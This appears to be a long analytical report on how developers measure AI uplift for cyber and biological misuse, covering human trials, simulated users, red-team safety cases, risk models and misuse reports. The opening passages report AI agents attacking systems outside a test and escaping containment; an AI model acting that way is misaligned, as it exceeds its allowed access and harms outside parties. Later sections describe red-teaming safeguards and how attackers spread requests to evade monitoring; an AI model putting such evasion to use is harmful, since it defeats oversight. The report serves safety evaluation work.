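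These changes need not make the tests much less realistic. If agents need the internet mainly to download tools, testers can allow access to the sites that supply those tools and block everything else. The main loss is that testers then have to simulate attacks that depend on contact with people. The institute is also adding checks that each task is correctly set up and solvable as intended. These checks will not catch everything, as the set-up mistake that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on the Zero Energy network showed later in the autumn.

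Other organisations had similar failures that summer, for different reasons. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident. He argues that the cases shared a lack of monitoring. After an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) had no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them.

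The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day of the discovery, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, but OpenAI reports that it heard only on 3 August, six days later. OpenAI now plans clearer rules for outside testers on monitoring, when to stop a test and whom to inform.

Observers disagreed about whether the test had been reasonable. The day after the disclosure, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was surprised by the open internet access but not at all surprised by the attacks, given that the filters were also off (Willison, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American, though he thought dedicated monitoring should have been running from the start. The finding was valuable, but the institute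 could have supplied the tools through much narrower access, so the open connection added a good deal of risk and fairly little of the realism the test was meant to have.

### Harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks

Trials with human participants have stricter limits. Breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries, even for research, so participants attack practice networks. The Biological Weapons Convention bars member states from developing or producing biological weapons, and national laws extend the ban to individuals. Many countries also restrict who may handle dangerous pathogens.

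Ethics committees, which review most research on people, also limit realistic tests. They weigh a study's risks against the value of what it might show. Participants can consent to some risk of infection for themselves, but not for their neighbours. A trial in which participants completed a truly dangerous task would also leave them knowing how to do it.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. Active Site's participants tried to make a harmless virus, Amazon's stopped at a written plan, and RAND's attacked practice systems. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher working on a cyber study who worried that uplift measured on unrealistic tasks would mean nothing. Another interviewee pointed out that a study has to restrict participants to a few routes to the harmful goal, and that finding no uplift on one does not rule it out on the others.

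A substitute also usually leaves out some of the steps on the route it does cover. The omitted steps affect the result as follows:

true ratio of success = ratio on the substitute × ratio on the omitted steps

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises the success rate on the substitute task from 6% to 12%, and that 10% of those who succeed could also complete the omitted steps without AI.

| Success on the omitted steps with AI | Whole task without AI | Whole task with AI | True ratio |
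|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (AI makes no difference) | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2 |
| 30% (AI helps) | 0.6% | 3.6% | 6 |
| 5% (AI misleads people) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1 |

The trial would show a doubling in all three cases. That ratio is right only if AI makes no difference to the steps the researchers left out, which are often too dangerous to test.

Textbooks and videos may also cover a harmless procedure better than a dangerous one. The control group would then do better on the substitute than on the real task, and the trial would understate uplift. But the model may also have learned more about the harmless procedure, which would have the opposite effect. A model that would refuse the dangerous request may help freely with the harmless one, so a trial of a substitute cannot measure how well a product's refusals work.

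The interviewees suggested asking subject experts, study designers and decision-makers, before a trial starts, how good a proxy the task is and what each possible result would mean for the real danger. This makes it harder for a company to treat the task as a close match when the result is reassuring and as a loose one when it is not, although it does not make the task more realistic.

### Results that arrive late

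Tests with people take much longer than automated ones, and companies seldom wait for them.

| Test | How long it took |
|---|---|
| RAND's retest of its cyber challenges with an AI agent | Under an hour per challenge |
| SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra | 22 days from first access to the model's release |
| RAND's cyber trial with people | About five months of fieldwork, then four months to publication |
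| Active Site's laboratory trial | Eight weeks in the laboratory, as part of more than a year's work |

If Active Site had started its laboratory sessions on the day SecureBio first had access to GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly five weeks of sessions would have remained when OpenAI released the model. Design, recruitment and analysis would have taken additional time. Paskov and colleagues note that rigorous studies of long tasks can take months or even years from design to completion.

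RAND's trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the results were published in May. Its participants used 2025 models through a chat window. By May, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which solved every challenge in RAND's retest, had been on sale for about three months. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, a year after RAND's fieldwork began. The trial is still a useful record of how people worked with chatbots and what they could do without them, but it is not a reliable estimate of current uplift.

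Money is one reason researchers do not simply repeat such trials. METR estimated that Active Site's study cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Using the models in RAND's retest cost less than $20 in total. That comparison leaves out the researchers' time and the cost of building the challenges, but it explains why developers can rerun an automated test on every new model and a human trial on very few. One interviewee complained that reviewers ask why a study did not include some other model, as if the researchers could rerun it without recruiting new people.

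A repeated trial may also be hard to compare with the original. People get better at using AI, so a higher score six months later could reflect a better model, more experienced users or both. Researchers could separate the two by giving some participants in the new trial the old model. If the participants and tasks are otherwise similar, and the old model gives more uplift than it did in the first trial, users have probably improved. The developer would have to keep the old model available.

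Reusing the control group's results from an earlier trial would cut the number of participants needed by about half. This may be reasonable for a few months, since practice with AI does little to help people who aren't allowed to use it in the trial. Reuse becomes riskier as search engines change and answers to the tasks spread online.

### Models that change during a study

The provider can also change the model, or the instructions, filters and tools around it, during a study without announcing it. One interviewee's team began designing a cyber experiment around public models that could run code and install programming tools. The team later got many more refusals from what was nominally the same model, and could no longer use the earlier version.

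Even a change that affects everyone at once makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose a model raises participants' success rate by 20 percentage points in the first month of a three-month study. An update then makes it refuse more often, and it raises the rate by only 5 points in each of the other two months. If participants do equal amounts of work each month, the measured average effect will be 10 points, which is not the effect of either version.

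A change that affects only some participants can produce a false finding. If researchers test novices in the spring and specialists in the summer, and the provider tightens its filters in between, the specialists will seem to gain less from AI because of the filters, not their training. This risk is greater in longer studies. Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% within two months of its launch, so a summer-long trial of that product would have covered two quite different sets of safeguards.

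Providers could prevent this by guaranteeing a fixed version throughout a study, with a label that identifies the filters, instructions and tools as well as the model. If they will not, researchers can at least watch for changes by sending the model the same requests every week. With about 75 requests, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 5% to 20%. Open-weight models avoid most of the problem because researchers can download one and keep it unchanged, although the websites it searches will still change.

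Researchers need to keep a version fixed when they are testing it to inform a decision about its release, though the result can still go out of date. A study of how a service affects its users over a year might sensibly let the product change and record when it did, since customers ordinarily use the product as it is updated.

### What published results leave out

Some results are never published. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine were public and four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns. The share of studies that go unpublished may well be higher inside AI companies, since only one interviewee worked for one.

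If worrying results are more likely to stay secret, the public evidence will look too reassuring. Suppose 10 trials find large uplift and 10 find little, and researchers publish all the reassuring results but only half of the worrying ones. Readers will then see large uplift in a third of the published trials (5 of 15), when the true share is half.

Published results often lack details that readers need. An interviewee complained that company reports on new models may not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or carried out an intensive planning exercise. If a company reports only that its model doubled novices' scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the novices had an afternoon with a chat window or a month with an agent. If scores doubled after an afternoon, they might rise further with more time, whereas a doubling after a month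 is probably closer to the most that such people could achieve. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the participants resembled the attackers described in the company's own policy.

Testers have good security reasons to withhold a full account of a dangerous task, including where people got stuck and where AI helped, because it could guide an attacker. But an attacker probably wouldn't benefit from knowing how many people took part, what training they had, how long they worked or which general types of tool they used. Companies may have commercial reasons to hide these details, for example if a test used an unreleased feature. They may also prefer not to draw attention to a weak test. Outside testers sometimes negotiate a right to publish in their contracts, but they have little bargaining power when they depend on the developer for access to the model.

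The institute's handling of the July incident suggests that testers can often disclose more. It published some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their own incidents, according to Inside AI Policy. Schneier could therefore check whether the agents had broken an instruction. Readers who thought the institute had caused the problem itself could also use the published evidence.

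Paskov and colleagues propose different levels of access for cases where full publication would be dangerous. The public would get enough to interpret the result, and vetted reviewers would see the sensitive material. An advisory board of scientists and security specialists could help decide what belongs at each level. This would work well only if the reviewers could publish their conclusions even when the developer disagreed.

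### Shared tasks, stored versions and staged releases

The interviewees also proposed libraries of tasks that a group of organisations would build and share. This would spread the cost and make results easier to compare. It would also reduce the harm done by secrecy, because readers would already know how hard a task was even if a company published little about its own trial. Governments have started to cooperate on methods, though not yet on a common set of tasks. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026.

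However, a fault in a shared task affects everyone who uses it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces several customers' disclosures in the summer of 2026 to a single scenario in one of its test environments. A library could spread a security mistake or a badly chosen task in the same way. If tasks leak, models may also learn the answers in training. And if every company tests the same few routes to harm, nobody will learn about the others. A library is therefore most useful as a common core to which each tester adds its own tasks.

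Secure access to stored versions of models would help with both delay and secrecy, since outsiders could check an old result or include an old model in a new trial. Developers would have to pay to store and run the models. They would also have to guard the stored versions, because one without safeguards would be well worth stealing. Researchers would need proof that the stored version matched the one in the original study, and methods for proving this are still at an early stage.

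Studies built into staged releases would be the quickest of these options, and fairly cheap, because companies often give a product to some customers before others anyway. Comparing earlier and later customers is fair only if the release order depends on something unrelated to the customers themselves, such as server capacity. Companies that worry about misuse start with the customers they trust most, but they could instead choose at random among similar customers on a waiting list.

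Even then, a staged release would detect only common kinds of harm. Suppose that a million people get early access, that ten of them attempt a serious attack, and that AI raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 5%. The expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, but the most likely number would be zero with or without AI. Companies could learn more about frequent offences such as fraud, or about lawful work that needs similar skills.

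Using a staged release to look for serious harm would also be ethically questionable, because any victims would be members of the public who had not agreed to take part. A company can justify watching for misuse during a gradual launch that it had good reason to think was safe, but it would be much harder to justify launching a product to find out whether it is dangerous.

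## Reaching conclusions without testing every user and tool

Developers release models much faster than they can run trials with every kind of user and tool, so they have to use the tests they've run to draw conclusions about the users and tools they left out. They can use testers who are better than any attacker, run agents without a user, simulate the users, build a model of the risk, or release the product gradually and watch how people use it. Each of these methods works for only some attackers.

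### Testers who are better than the attackers

If the best testers cannot get dangerous help from a model, weaker attackers with less access should not be able to get it either. A developer who could rely on this argument would not have to recruit testers who resemble attackers. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what the developer would have to assume. The testers must have thought of every route to harm that attackers could find. The practice task used in the test must be a necessary part of the real attack, so that a model that fails the task cannot help with the attack. And the testers must get at least as much out of the model as attackers will.

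The assumption about the task can easily be false. A model that cannot find software flaws would do badly on many hacking tests, but an intruder who buys stolen passwords does not need a flaw.

Testers can often get more from a model than the public can, because they can use a version without trained refusals and train it further, while the public gets a monitored service. Barnett and Thiergart think such testers can probably outperform amateurs, who lack resources and expertise. They are much less confident that testers can outperform states, which can hire their own specialists. The abilities of state programmes are also classified, so testers cannot know how skilled they would need to be to match them.

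Barnett and Thiergart point out that skilled attackers, such as a capable state, may find it easier to do the work themselves than to coax help out of a model that is no better than they are, unless the model offers new abilities or makes attacks much cheaper. This argument was more reassuring in 2024 than it is now that GPT-6 Astra has found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major software.

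Even if a test team is better than any single attacker at getting dangerous help from a model, many attackers combined can be more likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team has a 90% chance of finding a way and each amateur has a 0.5% chance. If 1,000 amateurs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%, and that person may post the method online.

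If a model's parameters are stolen or published, testers no longer have better access than attackers, who can then change the model just as the testers did. A developer of a closed model who relies on the argument therefore has to keep the parameters secure, but Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could steal them. For an open-weight model, the developer's only advantages over attackers are skill and money.

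The argument does not help when the testers succeed, as they now often do in cyber tests with the safeguards off. The developer then has to show that attackers cannot get past the safeguards. It can use the same reasoning here by testing the safeguards with a red team that is better than the attackers.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, to have outside experts review them, and to halt development when the justification is inadequate. They wrote that many of the assumptions could not be justified well at the time, so strictly enforcing this rule would probably have stopped most leading developers. Requiring only publication would burden developers far less, and readers could at least see which attackers a reassuring result covers.

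### Agents without people

A novice who understands nothing about a task can do no better than hand all of it to an agent. On this reasoning, an agent's score when working alone is an upper limit on what a novice could get from it. The Scale AI trial provides some evidence for this, since models often outscored the novices who used them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap in a medical trial.

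In one study, 1,298 people in Britain read short medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what the patient should do. On their own, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group, who mostly used web searches or their own knowledge. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left out symptoms. Even when a model did mention one, many people didn't include it in their answer. These models are old, but newer ones also can't take a symptom into account until they learn about it.

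Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio for checking whether the person contributes anything:

synergy = performance of person with AI ÷ the better of (person alone, AI alone)

A ratio above 1 means the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. In the medical trial, the ratio for naming a relevant condition was below 0.4. In the Scale AI trial, it was about 0.5 for molecular biology, using the best model's score. For Humanity's Last Exam it was about 1.3, although a few participants had found those questions online.

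A skilled person can raise the ratio well above 1 by taking over the step where the agent is weakest. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and an agent succeeds 95% of the time at each of the first nine but only 2% of the time at the last. Alone, it finishes about 1.3% of attempts. A specialist who succeeds at the last step 80% of the time raises that to about 50%. Such a step might involve bench work, legitimate access to a building, or noticing that a result is wrong when no program can check it. The agent's score alone therefore doesn't limit what the lone microbiologist in Zhang's taxonomy could achieve with its help.

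The agent's score is not a complete limit for novices either. A novice can receive a parcel or pour a liquid and the agent cannot, so for laboratory work the score covers only the part done on a computer. For the score to serve as a limit even there, the agent must have the best scaffold, the largest computing budget and the most attempts available to a novice.

A low score under those conditions is good evidence that novices could not carry out a purely computer-based attack with the same tools. A high score is less informative. The agent in RAND's retest solved every challenge, so the upper limit for novices was 100%, and the result doesn't show whether nearly all of them could do the same or hardly any. A developer can reasonably assume that nearly all could, because agent programs are getting easier to use and the gap between what the agent and its user can do is likely to shrink.

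### Simulated users

A language model can also play the user. It costs little, never drops out and can repeat a session thousands of times. Researchers compared simulated and real users several times in 2026, mostly in customer service, education, sales and medicine. They did not study misuse, but several of the errors they found in the simulations would badly distort an uplift trial.

Simulated users are unrealistically helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same AI agent serving them. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start and were less likely to lose their temper. About 29% of the people's messages were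 short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites another study in which more realistic simulated users made AI assistants look considerably worse.

Simulated users also know too much. In *“Act Like a 5th Grader” is Not Enough* (2026), Balog and Bakken asked models to answer reading questions as a typical Norwegian ten- or eleven-year-old would. Real pupils got 69% right, and the models got between 96% and 99%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did. Limiting how much of the text a model could hold in memory narrowed the gap, but a similar limit seems unlikely to remove a model's knowledge of virology.

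If a simulated novice in the control group already knew much of what the AI was supposed to teach, it would do well without help. The difference between the groups would then shrink towards zero, which could hide uplift completely.

Simulated users also rarely give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Telling the model that it was free to lose interest mostly shifted the error to the customers who did buy. A simulated attacker would probably also keep going when a real one would quit.

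Real users also vary more than simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI shop assistant with simulated customers and with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing which model played the customer moved the assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded in simulation but succeeded about 31% of the time with people. Part of this gap may be luck, because the researchers had picked tasks that the assistant failed in all five simulated runs, and it might have succeeded at some of them in a sixth.

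The simulation matched speakers of Standard American English best and speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English worst. A misuse test with simulated attackers could likewise be least reliable for attackers whose writing differs from most of the model's training text.

Bean and colleagues reran their medical trial with simulated patients. The models scored better than they had with real people, and the results varied less. The simulated results only weakly predicted where real people had done badly.

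Good user simulators are hard to tell from bad ones, because a simulated user can sound natural and still approve broken work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), which draws on 442,516 real sessions, describes a test in which researchers altered simulated users to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of four sets of checks detected it.

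Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. Misuse testers could do the same when choosing which sets of tools to include in a human trial, or when looking for faults in its tasks. The automated attackers that OpenAI uses to test its safeguards do not need to behave like real people, provided they are at least as good as real attackers at getting past the safeguards.

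### Turning a red team's effort into an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The case relies on safeguards slowing people down enough that many give up.

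Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. Banning the red team's accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead adds time for each ban that would have happened, based on a second test of how long people need to get around identity checks.

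The developer then puts the results into a formula for expected harm per year:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. Safeguards increase the time an attacker needs. For an attacker who makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days on an unprotected model and r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards, where E(r) is the time the red team needed to get r requests answered.

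Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year make an attempt, and that those who persist long enough have a 10% chance of success while the rest have none.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 1% | 0.1 |
| AI without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 4 |
| AI with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.5 |

The protected product adds 0.4 successes a year, compared with 3.9 for the unprotected model. But the red team measured only the extra 60 days. The 5% is a guess about how patient attackers are, and at 15% the product would add 1.4 successes a year. A developer that had set its limit at one extra success a year would release the product if it assumed 5%, but not if it assumed 15%.

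The full method has the same weakness. Of its seven inputs, the red-team test supplies one.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Harm per success | Expert judgement |
| Time attackers will spend | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the AI | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unprotected AI | Expert judgement based on capability tests |
| Requests made per day | Expert judgement based on capability tests |
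| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team test |

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and accept that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, although a helpful product may attract more people. They argue that a developer can allow for these problems by choosing cautious values throughout. That is sensible, but they also warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

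The case covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts have to judge that the model does not add much risk in any other way. A developer worried about trained biologists would need new estimates for them. It would also need a different red team, because its members must be more competent on average than the attackers they represent. The case therefore depends on the stronger-tester argument, but finding people who are better than novices at getting past safeguards is easier than finding people who are better than a state at everything.

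Testing continues after release because a far larger group of people will then look for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request past the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to reach the limit because attackers still needed time to complete their plans. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days or a handful of requests, and they leave such threats as an open problem. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the case as one of several possible paths. Others include showing that the model is too weak to be dangerous, or making society better able to withstand an attack.

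### From test scores to attackers nobody has tested

The nine cyber risk models by Murray and colleagues cover attackers from amateurs to the most capable states, including groups that no trial has recruited. They do this by linking risk to scores on two existing hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

The researchers split each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of intruders' methods. For each of five increasingly difficult tasks from the relevant test, experts estimated how an AI that could solve it would change the chance of completing a step, the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage. A single model of ransomware attacks on small firms required 50 such estimates from each expert, each with upper and lower limits. A program then repeatedly drew values from those ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

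This gives an answer for every group, but most of the answers are chains of guesses. For the ransomware model, the researchers approached 43 human experts, and nine agreed to take part. One of the nine gave an estimate a third the size of the figure for a world without AI, perhaps because they overlooked that figure, and another gave the same estimate for every task, however hard. For the other eight models, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

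Small errors in estimates become large when the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage are each half their true values, the total is 16 times too low. In the ransomware model, the simulated experts gave much lower quantities than the human experts, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

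Some results look like side effects of the method. In the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of late 2025 lowered the risk. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those for the figures without AI, which pulled the average down. The model of amateur phishing showed the largest increase, yet neither hacking test measures how well an AI deceives people. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), on using language models as expert panels, cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's.

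Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to rely less on experts, which is to fit an equation to past trials:

uplift = β₁ × score on test 1 + β₂ × score on test 2 + …

The β values measure how much uplift tends to change with each score. A developer could then forecast uplift for a new model from its scores, and run a trial with people only as a spot check or when the forecast was worrying. But only a few large trials exist so far, with different tasks and participants, and an equation with about as many β values as trials will fit those trials perfectly but predict almost nothing about new models. The medical trial also gives reason to doubt such forecasts, because Bean and colleagues found that the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them.

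*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best current approach to risk modelling. The European code of practice nevertheless asks companies for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

A risk model can still show which guesses matter. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking how the total changes if AI affects the chance of success or the harm per success. If a release decision stays the same across every plausible value, an error in the guess matters little. If the decision changes, as it did between 5% and 15% in the earlier example, the developer knows what to measure next or where to be cautious.

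### What real misuse shows

Through limited release and monitoring, a company can study real users instead of stand-ins, including attackers with their own motives and tools. The company gives the product to some customers, looks for misuse, and widens access if it finds little. This approach assumes that the early customers resemble the later ones, that the company can recognise misuse, and that it can act before much harm is done.

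Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop lists the seven areas of misuse as cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation, which is training one model on another's output. The cases include Russian-aligned spying on more than 20 organisations, Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, and break-ins by people linked to the ShinyHunters hacking group. Other cases had ties to Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

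These attackers range from students to state-aligned groups, which supports testing several profiles. Because some of them are undergraduates, student volunteers seem to be better stand-ins for some cyberattackers than one might expect, although students who run such an operation are probably more skilled and motivated than most volunteers.

The reports also show which tools people use. In August 2025, Anthropic already described attackers who had AI agents carry out cyberattacks instead of only asking for advice. A later analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that about two thirds of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concludes that orchestration, roughly how well people organise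 AI to carry out an attack, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does.

If that is right, a cyber trial that gives people only a chat window leaves out the most important tool. Testers should also recruit people who are good at directing agents, even if they know little about hacking. It would also mean that a person can still improve an agent's performance in cyberattacks, so an agent's score when working alone may understate what a good organiser could achieve with it.

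Murray and colleagues based their list of attack types on a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which drew on incident data held by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant. The types include phishing, malware and attacks that overload a website. Murray and colleagues found them too coarse for a risk model, since phishing is usually just one step in a longer attack.

These reports cover only the misuse that someone noticed. Suppose a product has 800 clumsy attackers and 200 skilled ones, and the company catches half of the clumsy ones but only 5% of the skilled ones. It will ban 400 clumsy attackers and 10 skilled ones, so skilled attackers will make up about 2% of the banned accounts even though they are 20% of the attackers. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September report claims that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. The same problem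 affects that claim, because the best state hackers may be the ones nobody caught.

Misuse reports also lack a control group, so they can show that an attacker used Claude but not whether the attack would have failed without it. Their figures are more useful for estimating how many people attempt misuse, though one person may hold several accounts and a company sees only its own customers.

Anthropic used its analysis to improve the classifiers used to identify high-risk users, so monitoring can make a closed product safer while people are using it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because it can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. By the time evidence of misuse appears elsewhere, the copies may have spread widely.

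Even for a closed product, monitoring can come too late if a single attack is catastrophic. A company that spots a new kind of fraud after the first 100 cases can prevent most of the next 10,000, but if the first case is an engineered epidemic, the company can learn from it only after people have been harmed.

Monitoring can still stop a slow attack before it happens. If each of an attacker's 300 requests had an independent 2% chance of alerting the company, the chance of at least one alert would be over 99%. A careful attacker would lower that chance by spreading the work over several accounts and companies and asking an open-weight model the most suspicious questions.
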